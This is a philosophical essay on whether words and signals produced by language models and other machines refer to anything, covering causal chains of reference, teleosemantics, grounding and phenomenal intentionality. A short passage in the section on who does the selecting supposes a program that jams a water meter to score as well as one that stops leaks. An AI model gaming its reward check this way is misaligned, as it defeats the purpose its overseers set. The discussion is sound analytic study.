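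The comparison with counting is also misleading. Counting "and" doesn't teach anyone to use the word "Kant", but training produces a system that uses "Kant" much as the books do. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain why the low-level process may not matter. A photocopier responds to ink, not words, but the words on its copies still refer because it reliably reproduces the words on the page. If they are right, pointing out that the computer is processing statistics isn't enough, and Wheeler needs to show that training loses the connection between names and their bearers.

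### Do words refer, or do people?

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept Mandelkern and Linzen's argument for at most a narrow class of words. A chain for "Peano" can end at a man, but it is hard to say where a chain for "democracy" or "love" would end. "Here" and "now" depend on where and when someone is speaking, and a language model doesn't seem to be anywhere in the relevant sense. Koch extends the argument to any word that people could introduce by pointing to samples and meaning "things of the same type", which he thinks includes "money" and "point guard", but this still leaves out "here". That is less of a problem for the programs at the pipes, since a program that reads a particular sensor has a location that "here" could pick out.

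Baggio and Murphy also object more generally that people, not words, refer to things. "Lion" by itself picks out nothing, though a speaker can use "that lion" to refer to an animal. Luke's message and the ants' trail present a reader with the same marks, and for all she knows, a bug in the phone produced the message. Baggio and Murphy conclude that the difference lies in the reader, who suspects an intention behind the message but not behind the trail. But she can be wrong. If a bug did produce the message, she is mistaken about its origin, and origin is a difference between the two cases that doesn't lie in her.

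They also imagine engineers training a model entirely on ant tracks that happen to spell English sentences, and the model becoming as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. They think this would obviously tell us nothing about reference. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because the tracks have no history of referring to anything. If anything, the example supports their claim that history matters, since the two models might write the same sentences.

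Baggio and Murphy recognise that it would be awkward to say that machine text never refers to anything. If "Peano" in a machine-written biography refers to nobody, nothing in the biography can be false of Peano. They suggest that the characters a model plays, rather than the model itself, might count as members of our linguistic communities. They compare present models to Codsworth, a robot in the *Fallout* games whose voice comes from recordings of a man who died long ago. Codsworth only seems to belong to a linguistic community. On this view, the same would be true of machines that went on talking after human extinction, unless they had minds of a suitable kind. The objection therefore makes reference depend on speakers with the right cognitive abilities, and a further argument would be needed to show that only humans could have them.

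### Libraries and new names

Lederman and Mahowald consider how much can be explained without attributing a mind to the model. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has proposed that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. A library's books refer to Shakespeare because of what their authors wrote. If a loose page about him blows into a faulty photocopier, the accidental copies refer to him too. Lederman and Mahowald argue that new sentences can also have derived meaning, so the proposal can apply to language models even though they write new sentences.

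Lederman and Mahowald begin with a program that copies single words at random from human texts. Each word keeps its reference, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words have no meaning as a sentence, because only chance put them together. Another program takes that sentence from a human text and replaces the name, which gives "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. Since grammatical sentences can still be nonsense, Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a language model has to preserve *intelligibility* as well as grammar. They think that models do this, because a model that learns from sensible text writes sensible text, and one that learned from gibberish would presumably write gibberish.

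Newly coined names are harder to explain. When GPT-4 invented "Marion Starlight" as a name for Robespierre, it had no earlier use to copy. Lederman and Mahowald also imagine a model that draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then describes it, though they assume models can do this without testing it. They look for a human source for the reference of such names and find a problem with each candidate. The people who rated the model's answers don't seem essential, because a model without this feedback could probably coin names too. If the designers' purpose were decisive, whether the same model's names had meaning could depend on whether a team built it as a chatbot or to score sentences. There may be no user with intentions, since a random program could generate the request by chance. They consider the reader's interpretation the most promising source, but a reader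 could just as easily find meaning in marks that the wind has made in sand.

Kripke's Neptune example suggests another answer. Leverrier fixed the reference of a new name with a description in old words. Similarly, GPT-4 introduced "Marion Starlight" with a description in words it had from human texts, such as "French Revolution" and "Committee of Public Safety". Koch allows that a model could in principle introduce a name this way. The comparison with a library could then survive, because the new name would get its reference from the words around it. But a description can also just give information about someone who already has the name, so something has to determine that this one introduces it. Leverrier's decision did this for Neptune. The random request rules out any such decision by the user, so the problem is smaller than it first seemed but remains.

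### How "Madagascar" changed its reference

The philosopher Gareth Evans found a case in which a chain of the kind Kripke describes ends at the wrong thing. Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, tells a simplified version. Until the thirteenth century, "Madagascar" was a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard it from sailors and intended to use it as they did, but he somehow came to believe that Madagascar was an island. His *Travels* spread both the name and the mistake, and mapmakers drew a large island off the east coast of Africa. In about 1500 a storm-blown Portuguese captain, Diogo Dias, came upon a large island there and took it for the one on his map. (In reality his crew called it Saint Lawrence, and the other name came later. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) places the decisive change in the sixteenth century.)

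Everyone in this story meant to use the name as earlier speakers had, and nobody decided to rename anything. Yet "Madagascar" now refers to the island, whereas it would still refer to part of the mainland if an unbroken chain were enough. Kripke responded that speakers' present intention to talk about the island overrides the old connection. Evans proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information its users associate with it, which for centuries has been the island.

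Michaelson keeps the idea of a chain but allows that someone can start a new one without meaning to. Whether a slip is a mere mistake or a first naming may depend on what happens afterwards. He compares this to Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies", which count as the first scat singing only because a style grew out of them. Dias's use of "Madagascar" began a new chain because people went on using the name to coordinate their thoughts and actions about the island.

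The case is a problem for Koch's claim that training guarantees continuity. Polo had the intention to conform that training is supposed to replace, and the reference changed anyway. The same could happen where every later link is a machine. Suppose human records call a certain pumping station "Northgate". After all humans are gone, a program miscopies a map and puts the name on a different station. Other programs learn the name from its messages. For three centuries they log the second station's pressures under "Northgate" and send repair robots there, leaving the first station to rust.

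On Evans's account, "Northgate" now refers to the second station because the information comes from there. Koch adapts this account to language models by treating statistics about the words around a name as information and tracing them back to the source of the human authors' information. In the later part of this chain the authors are machines, so one would have to trace the statistics back to what their sensors and robots encountered. On Michaelson's account, the copying error turned out to be the first naming of the second station, if coordinated action can establish a name without thought. Kripke's response gives the same result only if the machines can intend to talk about the second station.

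The old human maps would still exist, and a program that checked them in the first week would have found a mistake. After three centuries, they would only show what "Northgate" used to refer to, just as a medieval document wouldn't show that everyone today misuses "Madagascar". Human records can therefore help machines keep a word's old reference, but they can't by themselves stop it from changing.

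### Inherited words and invented signals

If reference is passed along chains of use, human extinction needn't break them. The message "leak" would keep its reference after the last human died, as long as machines can be links in the chain and nothing like the "Northgate" error occurs. Humans would have given the message its meaning but wouldn't be needed to maintain it. Putnam's division of labour complicates this a little, because a speaker who relies on experts for "elm" seems to need experts. But past use also ties the word to elms, and machines that could tell the trees apart could replace the experts.

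The signal "k7" has no earlier chain to join, so it needs a first naming. Kripke points out that somebody who decides to use "Glunk" for the man he calls "Glunk" has not named anyone. Two programs would be in the same position if each used "k7" only for whatever the other used it for. Koch thinks that language models can't name things by pointing, because they have no direct contact with the world, but the programs at the pipes have sensors. If one of them first sent "k7" when water was escaping, and the programs went on to use the signal to coordinate their response to leaks, that first use could turn out to be an unintended naming of the kind Michaelson describes.

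It would still be unclear what the signal named. A person who points at some nuggets and names the substance already has the idea of a substance, so they can mean that rather than the colour. When a program first sends "k7", water is escaping, pressure is dropping and the sensor is giving a particular reading, and the program may have no prior idea of any of these. A chain could pass on any of them as the reference of "k7", so something else has to determine which, perhaps the signal's function for the machines that use it.

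## Meaning from function and selection

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. On the most common explanation, this is because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping, while the noise was a side effect. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping, which is why we say it is failing. *Teleosemantics* is a family of theories that explain content by such functions. Pumping explains why there are hearts. If escaping water, rather than the drop in pressure or the sensor reading, similarly explains why the programs at the pipes came to use "k7", then the signal may be about escaping water.

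### The frog and the pellet

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* introduces the approach through the cruder theory that a mental state represents whatever causes it. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. On the crude theory, the state that cats usually cause now represents cats or crumpled paper, so the person made no mistake. The same reasoning would make every error a correct representation of something else.

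Fred Dretske tried to use functions to explain how a representation can be wrong. For Dretske, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as it never rings when no one is there. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels would ring them, and the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor. He argued that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. It gets this function because evolution or learning recruited it to indicate something and so guide behaviour, and it keeps the function even when it fails to indicate that thing.

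Dretske saw that this might not settle what a state represents. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them upwards, which kills them. One could say the bacteria have misrepresented where the low-oxygen sediment is, or that they have correctly represented the local magnetic field. Both descriptions fit the explanation of why they have magnets.

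Ruth Millikan instead explains what a representation means by looking at whatever uses it. When a beaver splashes its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped past beavers only when there was danger, so on Millikan's account the splash means danger, even if many splashes are false alarms. The account also applies within one animal, when one part of the brain produces a state and another part acts on it.

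The standard test case is a frog that darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. This is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet. Millikan thinks the frog's visual state represents food, because snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when food was there. A frog that snaps at a pellet is therefore making a mistake. Karen Neander argues that evolution can't have selected the visual system for responding to nutritional value, because a frog's eye can't detect it. She thinks the state represents something small, dark and moving, and so is correct about the pellet. On her account, the frog would still be in error if brain damage made it snap at its own limbs.

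Both accounts allow for error, but they disagree about which snaps are errors. The frog's evolutionary history doesn't decide between them, since the look of the prey and its food value both help to explain why frogs have the detector. Critics add that Millikan's account may make contents too specific. Snapping at a fly did an ancestral frog no good if the fly carried a disease or a crow was standing nearby, but it would be odd to say the frog represents *uninfected food with no crow about*.

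Messages between machines resemble the beaver's splash, since one program sends them and another acts on them. Suppose the programs kept using "k7" because closing the valve in response saved water. Closing the valve saves water only when water is escaping, so on Millikan's account "k7" means that water is escaping. Neander's account gives the same answer. She holds that when a system responds to one thing as a means of responding to another, its state represents the second. The program responds to the drop in pressure as a means of responding to the leak that causes it. The frog can't respond to nutritional value in this way, because nutritional value has no effect on its eye.

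This partly solves the problem of what a first use of "k7" would name. The sensor reading and the pressure drop are only means of finding leaks, so "k7" is false when the seven o'clock showers set it off. But a problem like the one with the crow arises here too. Closing the valve saves nothing if the leak is upstream of it, so the history doesn't clearly rule out the content *water is escaping beyond the valve*.

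### Swampman

Donald Davidson supplied the best-known objection to such accounts. In his thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate, Swampman, seems to talk and think just as Davidson does. But he has no history of evolution or learning, so his states have no functions and, according to teleosemantics, no content. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues who were otherwise sympathetic to such theories. Swampman was the most important reason they gave for not accepting them.

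Defenders can reply that recognising thoughts in everyday life doesn't make people experts on what thoughts are, just as recognising water doesn't make anyone a chemist. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the corresponding verdict about an imagined network whose random starting values happen to match those of a fully trained language model. It would produce the same sentences, but nothing in its past would make some of them successes and others failures, so its states would represent nothing. Even a short period of training would begin to change that, and presumably the same is true of Swampman once he starts to learn.

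This makes the verdict easier to accept, though it is still strange that Swampman isn't thinking about coffee when he first asks for one. But anyone who rejects teleosemantics for this reason accepts that content can exist without a history or an interpreter, since Swampman could be alone in the swamp. The objection therefore doesn't support the view that meaning needs human interpreters.

It also matters less for language models than one might expect. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a theory based solely on evolution will be hard to apply to them, and asks whether learning, design and a state's role in a system could supply content instead. Most teleosemantic theories already allow functions to come from learning, and language models are trained extensively.

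### Five kinds of grounding

*The Vector Grounding Problem* is about whether it was the right kind of training. Coelho Mollo and Millière first distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. The word "dog" has *referential* grounding if something connects it to dogs. It has *sensorimotor* grounding if the system connects it to the sight of a dog or the feel of stroking one, and *relational* grounding if the system connects it to words like "pet" and "furry". *Communicative* grounding is what two speakers do to make sure they are using "dog" in the same way. *Epistemic* grounding links the word to a store of facts, like the rules that the early medical program MYCIN used to diagnose infections.

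Coelho Mollo and Millière think that only referential grounding matters for their problem. Each of the others connects a representation to more representations, and one still has to ask what connects *those* to dogs. (They make a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow.)

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. It is fairly easy to show that a language model's states carry such information, because human text connects the model to things indirectly, much as other people's talk connects most of us to enriched uranium. It is harder to show that the states have the right function, because pre-training rewards a model only for predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can still give a model's states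 functions that concern the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is about preference tuning, the stage of training that uses people's choices between answers. Suppose these people always choose the more truthful answer. Internal states that carry information about the facts help the model produce such answers, and training strengthens them for that reason. These states then have the function of tracking the facts, even in a model that often gets facts wrong. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that such a marginal step in training could hardly determine whether a model has content, since models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a model is doesn't matter, because many simple animals have states with content.

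They argue more tentatively that pre-training can be enough in limited domains. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned only to predict the next move in written records of the board game Othello, without being given the rules or shown a board. Researchers found patterns in its internal activity that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they altered the activity so that a disc changed from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

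This is good evidence that the network was using a record of the board and not just a list of common sequences. But the moves so far completely determine the state of an Othello board, which is true of very little else that people write about. Coelho Mollo and Millière also stress that games have fixed rules and pieces, which ordinary conversation lacks.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) discusses a case closer to ordinary language. Researchers found that some models name a country's capital partly by adding a particular vector to their internal state. The vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" also turned "China" into "Beijing" when the researchers added it in another context, though it had no effect in 37% of cases. So the models use a relation that matches the one between countries and capitals, but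 it could still be a relation between words that people tend to write together.

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that hardly anybody hears about it for a while. A model that still names Warsaw as the capital succeeds if its task is to predict what people write, but fails if its task is to answer correctly. Williams thinks the model's task depends on what its training has reinforced. Pre-training alone favours the likely word, whether or not it is true, whereas preference tuning can favour the true answer.

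### Does a machine need senses and a body?

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They aren't necessary if tuning a text-only model for truth is enough to give it reference. To show that they aren't sufficient, Coelho Mollo and Millière cite CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. Its training rewarded correct matches but set no further standard of success in the world, so they doubt that its states refer to anything.

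Simply attaching a language model to a robot doesn't help either. In the robot SayCan, the language model breaks a request, such as cleaning up a spilled drink, into steps that a separate system carries out. But nobody adjusted the language model based on whether the robot succeeded, so the body adds nothing to what the model's words refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière think robots such as RT-2 are different, because engineers further trained the model itself to produce movements that achieve physical goals.

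Harnad (2025) argues for the opposite conclusion in *Language writ large*, through a long dialogue with GPT-4. He holds that grounding always works from the bottom up, so definitions, like those in the Chinese dictionary, help only someone who already understands enough words. Harnad and his co-workers estimated that about a thousand words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary, though many different sets of that size would work. A learner must acquire a starting set like this by dealing with things directly, for example by finding out through trial and error which are good to eat. Like a dictionary, GPT-4 can explain a new word to someone who knows the words in the explanation, but Harnad thinks it lacks even the indirect grounding that definitions give people, because it has never learned any words by dealing directly with things.

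Coelho Mollo and Millière criticise Harnad's earlier version of this view on the grounds that a link to the senses is only a link to another representation, since a camera outputs more numbers. That is a fair point against merely pairing words with pictures, but Harnad also requires his learner to recognise things and respond to them correctly, and to learn this from the consequences of its mistakes. Such learning is a kind of selection by results, which is what Coelho Mollo and Millière think reference requires. Their main disagreement with Harnad is over whether the results can come as somebody's verdict on a piece of text. Harnad's condition doesn't require a human, since a robot with the full range of human abilities would satisfy it, although he thinks that understanding also has a felt side.

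### A borrowed connection

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that text can't carry this kind of feedback. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article cites work from 2026.) Philosophers developed teleosemantics for animals like the frog. A frog's fly detector stops firing when the fly leaves, and the frog goes hungry if the detector misfires. A language model's states came from text about flies, and training selected them for producing text that readers approve of. The raters know about the world, but the model receives only their score for a piece of writing. On this view, the model's only connection to the world is derived from the raters'.

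In Cojocariu's main example, settlers take a language model from Earth to Mars. Their language soon adapts. "Outside" comes to suggest a lethal vacuum, and the meaning of "heavy" shifts with the weaker gravity. The model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until the settlers' writing gets into its training data.

This shows that the model is out of date, not that its words fail to refer. If a settler's aunt on Earth wrote a letter with the same advice, it would be terrible advice because it was about going outside. Cojocariu could point out that the aunt has been outside and the model hasn't. But then the argument rests on the aunt's experience, and it no longer matters that the model's words lag behind events on Mars.

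A system's states can also be about the world when someone else sets the standard of success. Breeders selected sheepdogs for the breeders' own purposes, and the dogs' states are still about sheep. But a sheepdog sees sheep, and here Cojocariu has a better point. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and the raters hadn't heard, they would reward "Warsaw", and training would go exactly as if the capital hadn't moved. So the function of the model's states may be to track what raters believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer, much as Neander would, that raters generally believe a city is the capital because it is, so the model matches the facts by matching their beliefs. That seems right when raters are well informed, but when they are guessing or simply like a confident tone, there is little reason to say that training has given the model states about the world.

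Even if this objection works against chatbots, it doesn't apply to programs that learned "k7" by losing and saving water, because they never learned from text and the water itself determined which signals survived. Cojocariu would presumably still deny that "k7" has meaning, because the article describes grounding as something living organisms achieve through experience. That requirement is separate from the argument about selection.

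### Who does the selecting?

If content comes from selection, it matters whether a human has to do the selecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of how meaning first arises can't rely on functions that depend on somebody's intentions, because intentions already have meaning. Natural selection meets this requirement, but human ratings don't, because a rater has to read an answer and judge it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's connection to the world came through people, but they deny that its states therefore need people to interpret them now.

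In practice, humans often rate answers only indirectly. As Williams explains, developers commonly train a second network to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. They can also have another language model rate the answers, following written instructions. Either kind of automated rater could keep working after all humans were gone, though its standards would still come from them. But like an uninformed rater, one that has only old text to go on will keep rewarding "Warsaw" indefinitely, and nothing will correct either it or the model it trains. If the rater had access to a sensor or a current register, a change in the facts could change its ratings.

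Automatic checks rely less on human judgement. When a training procedure runs a model's code and favours whatever works, the outcome depends on what the computer does rather than on anyone's opinion of the code. States in the model that survive because they track how programs behave would have the function of tracking it. Similarly, when a program learns Othello by playing against copies of itself, the position on the board determines whether it wins or loses. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) claims that language models add nothing to the grounding they get from humans and can only subtract from it by making things up. That claim is hard to maintain for a model trained with such checks, because the model can learn things about code that weren't in any human text.

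Checking by running code can give a model states about files and variables, but it is hard to see how it could give the model states about dogs. A check can also reward something other than what it was meant to reward. If training favours programs that leave the water meter with a low reading, a program that jams the meter will do as well as one that stops leaks, and "k7" might then be about the meter.

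A defender of the origin claim could say the meaning still starts with people, because they usually choose the check. But choosing what counts as success isn't interpreting a signal, and in the version without a builder, nobody chooses anything. There is also no meter to jam, because a program survives to be copied only if the water is still there. By the standards teleosemantics applies to frogs, this is as good a case of selection as any other.

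### Function and the two test cases

The machines that learned from human text still have that history after humans die out. If training gave the internal states that produce the message "leak" the function of tracking escaping water, those states keep that function, for the same reason that a sheepdog's states are still about sheep after the last breeder has died.

The message's meaning over the following centuries is less certain, because some philosophers think that functions depend on *recent* selection. Penguins' flippers descend from forelimbs that evolution once selected for flight, but flight isn't their function now. Suppose the machines keep training one another, guided only by one another's approval. The states behind "leak" could then lose the function of tracking water and acquire the function of winning approval. If the training depends on whether closing the valve saved water,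 they will keep their old function. If training stops, one proposal is that a trait keeps its function as long as it remains useful, and "leak" is useful while pipes still burst. So the message may need something to maintain its meaning, but its role in saving water can do that.

This account gives the signal "k7" a meaning more readily than accounts based on intentions or chains of use do, because the programs don't need to intend anything and no earlier use has to name anything. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) concludes that a language model's grounding still comes from human dealings with the world, which have shaped language. That is plausible for "leak", but "k7" had no human language to inherit a meaning from. If the programs came to rely on "k7" because it coincided with escaping water, it means that water is escaping, and the origin claim is false.

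Someone could still object that nothing really counts as success for these programs. Starving is bad for a frog that misses the fly, but a program that loses the water only stops running, and it isn't obvious that this is bad for the program.

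## Meaning from consciousness and need

A frog presumably feels hunger, which may be why starving is bad for it in a way that stopping isn't bad for a program. Some philosophers think that meaning also begins with feeling. They hold that only conscious states are about anything in their own right, and that everything else, including words, gets its meaning from them.

The consciousness at issue here is *phenomenal consciousness*, the felt side of mental life, such as what it is like to taste sugar or have a toothache. A state has *phenomenal intentionality* if it is about something purely because of how it feels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), a few philosophers think that all aboutness is of this kind, while most supporters hold only that every other kind derives at least partly from it. In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research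 Program*, Kriegel contrasts this view, on which aboutness begins with experience, with accounts such as teleosemantics, on which it begins when something inside a creature tracks something outside it.

### The duplicate and the crooked picture

The best-known argument, from Horgan and Tienson (2002), starts from what experience is like. Someone who sees a red pen on a table experiences the red as the colour of a thing in front of her, not as a feature of her own mind. Horgan and Tienson conclude that experience already presents a world. They then imagine her *phenomenal duplicate*, a being whose experience has always been exactly like hers. It could be a brain in a vat, fed signals by a computer. When she sees a picture hanging crooked, the duplicate has the same experience, which is accurate only if there is a crooked picture in front of it. So the two share this content, even if there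 are no pictures near the vat. Horgan and Tienson extend the argument to her beliefs about what she sees, and then to thoughts that go well beyond it, such as wondering whether to cook meatloaf.

In *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, Bailey and Richards (2013) find too little reason to think that experience determines even beliefs about what one perceives, and they doubt that it determines any content beyond perception. Horgan and Tienson themselves accept that, even if experience supplies content, reference requires the right relation to the world. A duplicate that has never had any connection to Bill Clinton can have thoughts that seem to be about him, but those thoughts refer to nobody.

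Even if experience has content, other things might have it too. Kriegel reports that philosophers who think they don't most often argue from how precise our thoughts are. They claim that only experience can make content precise without outside help, and that basic content must be precise in this way, so only experience has basic content. In their usual example, which comes from Quine, a state that tracks rabbits also tracks undetached rabbit parts, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also such parts. But according to Horgan and Tienson, thinking that rabbits have tails feels different from thinking something similar about collections of rabbit parts, and the feeling determines which thought it is. Teleosemantics had trouble with this kind of precision, because the frog's history didn't determine whether the content was food or something small, dark and moving.

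For this to work, thoughts must have a feel of their own that varies with their content. Ambiguous sentences offer some support for that. "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay, and the two readings do seem to feel different. Sceptics put the difference down to the images and emotions that accompany the words. The philosopher Angela Mendelovici suggested a harder test, using a thousand-sided figure and a million-sided figure that both look like circles. One person wrongly believes that "megagon" means a thousand-sided figure, and thinks of the word while looking at one. Another knows that it means a million-sided figure, and thinks of the word while looking at one of those. The figures look the same to them and they have the same word in mind, so any difference between their experiences must come from the thoughts themselves.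 One might doubt that there is any such difference, yet the thoughts plainly differ in content. Mendelovici has since concluded that the feel of thought is not rich enough to supply all the content people attribute to it, and she treats the rest as something less than genuine aboutness.

It is also unclear why basic content has to be so precise. The signal "k7" may not distinguish between water escaping and water escaping beyond the valve, but a signal with imprecise content is still about something.

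### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

Searle's *connection principle*, from the early 1990s, counts an unconscious state as mental only if it could give rise to a conscious one. This allows for beliefs people rarely think about, such as the belief that monkeys like bananas. Searle argues that every state that is about something represents it in a particular way, as someone can think of Superman without thinking of him as Clark Kent. In his view, only consciousness can settle how a state represents its object, because facts about behaviour and unconscious brain processes leave this open. He concludes that an unconscious state represents something only through its link to a possible conscious state.

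Many of the states that cognitive scientists study, such as those that guide early vision, fail this test because they can never become conscious. In *Consciousness and accessibility*, Block doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether such states count as mental. In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore complain that Searle's whole argument is that he can't think of anything else that would separate real aboutness from the fake kind. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke raised a different problem. A man whose conscious thoughts about women are all fair may still treat them unfairly, and we would naturally say that he has sexist beliefs, whatever he is disposed to think.

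Machines can also seem to represent one thing in two ways. Suppose a maintenance program lists the same pump twice, as "P4" and as "basement pump". It orders a repair for P4 while its records show the basement pump in good condition. Its behaviour depends on which label it is using, much as Lois Lane's depends on whether she thinks she is talking to Superman. Searle would answer that the program only behaves *as if* it represented the pump. But then consciousness is already part of what he means by representing something in a particular way, which is roughly Robert Van Gulick's objection.

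### Does meaning have to be felt?

Masi (2026), in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, brings this tradition to bear on language models. The argument comes to this:

1. Patterns of ink, bits or sensor readings mean nothing until a mind takes them in.
2. Minds understand the world through what it is like to experience it. They know wetness by the feel of water, for instance, and mass by the way a thing resists a push.
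3. More text, human feedback, cameras and robot bodies give a machine more patterns and more relations among them, but they don't guarantee experience.
4. So a machine has meaning of its own only if it is conscious.

Masi calls the conclusion plausible, not proven, and leaves open whether machines could be conscious. The argument's first problem is its claim about patterns, which nobody who accepts teleosemantics would grant. Masi correctly objects that teleosemantics can't explain why meaningful states *feel* significant, but a theory of what makes a signal be about water doesn't also have to explain why water matters to anybody. "Meaning" can refer to what a signal is about or to why that matters, and the argument tends to shift between the two.

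The evidence about perception is less favourable than Masi suggests. In Project Prakash, doctors in India treated children aged 8 to 17 who had been blind from birth. Once they could see, the children struggled to pick out by sight objects they knew by touch. They improved within days and had nearly mastered it within months. Masi takes this to show that meaning emerges when different kinds of experience come together. But the children had visual experience from the start and lacked the connection between sight and touch. We can't tell from the study whether a system without experience could learn the same connection.

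People blind from birth can also talk about colours. Masi accepts this and compares how they learn to the way language models learn from others, adding that blind people have touch, sound and taste to support what they learn. But it isn't obvious how the taste of an apple helps the word "red" refer to the colour. What other people say about red things seems to help more.

Unconscious perception is a more direct problem. In blindsight, people with damage to the main visual area of the brain say they see nothing, yet they can often identify what is in front of them. Whatever guides their answers seems to be about the object, even though they aren't conscious of it. Masi replies that they may have experiences they can't report or remember. If they do, a person's sincere denial of experience is weak evidence, which makes it harder to be sure that a machine has none. Masi proposes looking for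 glaringly irrational mistakes, but concedes that language models' failures don't prove they lack consciousness. Conscious people also make remarkable mistakes, as Oliver Sacks's patient did when he mistook his wife for a hat.

Wilson (2003), in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, tried a simpler test on himself. He thought that George Bush was President, and the thought came with sights and sounds of a speech on CNN. After doodling and walking around the room, he had a thought with the same content but noticed nothing distinctly Bush-like. A defender can reply that different experiences may fix the same content, but the second thought would still have needed some suitable experience, and Wilson didn't find one. One person's introspection is weak evidence, though Horgan and Tienson also rely on introspection.

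### Copying hieroglyphs

Even if meaning requires consciousness, consciousness may not be enough. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines somebody copying Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and draws every sign on purpose but has no idea what the inscription says. From this Krzanowski argues as follows:

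1. A system's symbols have meaning of its own only if it is committed to what they say, so that it has beliefs that can be right or wrong for the system itself.
2. The copier is conscious and has a purpose, but has no such commitment to what the inscription says.
3. So consciousness and purpose together don't guarantee meaning of one's own.
4. A language model works by optimising probabilities, and nothing in that process commits it to the truth of anything.
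5. So consciousness alone wouldn't give a language model meaning of its own, and its text seems meaningful because people project meaning onto it.

This does not conflict with Masi's point about the copier, since a thing can be necessary without being sufficient. Supporters of phenomenal intentionality can also say that the copier has the wrong experience. Galen Strawson pointed out that someone who knows French and someone who doesn't can hear the same sounds in a French news broadcast, but only the first has the experience of understanding it.

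The further step, to the claim that readers project meaning onto a model's words, is much weaker. The inscription, like the clay tablet, means what its scribes used the signs to mean, even if an Egyptologist misreads it, and a model's words might likewise get their meaning from human use. Krzanowski answers that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would be just as fluent. The model trained on ant tracks would be too, but actual language models learned from text that people used to mean something.

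The condition about commitment doesn't mention people either. Krzanowski says the biological or social route to meaning doesn't matter, as long as a system's states can be right or wrong *for the system itself*. One explanation of that phrase is that the system suffers when it gets things wrong.

### Something to lose

*Enactivists* think organisms create meaning by staying alive. As Masi describes their view, food and threats have no meaning in themselves, but they come to matter to an organism because it has to find food and avoid threats. This doesn't obviously require consciousness, since the magnetic bacteria in ocean sediment have needs but presumably feel nothing.

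Bennett (2023), in *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors*, gives a mathematical version in which needs take the form of feelings. It starts from Grice's idea that meaning depends on intention. An intention is a goal, and Bennett argues that goals ultimately come from feelings, which organisms have because of natural selection. Something that isn't driven by feelings therefore means nothing by what it says.

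In the formal version, a symbol consists of a set S of situations, a set D of the decisions that would be correct in them, and a set M of the rules that pick out exactly those decisions from all the available ones. For the program that controls the valve, S might contain the arrival of "k7", D closing the valve, and M a rule leading from one to the other. An organism's symbols are those it can form by generalising from experience. A function *f* assigns each symbol a feeling, and a function *n* assigns it a number for how strongly the organism prefers it. A situation means something to the organism if it belongs to the S of at least one of these symbols. When several symbols fit, the organism uses the one with the highest *n* to interpret the situation and decide what to do.

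This makes the view precise, but it doesn't prove that feelings are necessary, because Bennett includes them in the definition of an organism. The choice among symbols depends only on *n*, so an engineer could leave out *f* and set *n* directly without changing how the program responds to "k7".

Bennett concludes that the language models of 2023 meant nothing, because whatever drove them came from their users' prompts. The proposed remedy is to simulate human feelings. A reward function, which scores outcomes, could do this if we set aside what feelings are like from the inside. The programs that learned "k7" by losing and saving water may already have had such a score. Masi would be unlikely to accept that as a feeling, and it is unclear why a low score should be worse for a program than a high one.

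### Does the subject have to be human?

Dogs and frogs have needs and are presumably conscious, so their states can have meaning of their own on any of these views. A conscious machine's states could too. But suppose the machines still sending "leak" after human extinction feel nothing and need nothing. Their message then has only borrowed meaning, as it did before. If that meaning came from the English speakers who established the word's use, it can survive their deaths, just as the clay tablet's meaning survived the scribe's. If it depended on readers projecting meaning onto the log, it ended with the last reader, even if conscious animals that can't read the log are still alive.

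According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kriegel holds that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would ascribe to it. This interpreter would be perfectly rational and know all the other facts, but it doesn't have to exist. Kriegel proposed this for states of mind, but if it also applies to messages, "leak" could keep its meaning in a world with nobody in it. The ideal interpreter might even ascribe *water is escaping* to "k7". But it would have to base this on something, presumably the signal's history of saving water, and then it is hard to see what the interpreter's consciousness adds.

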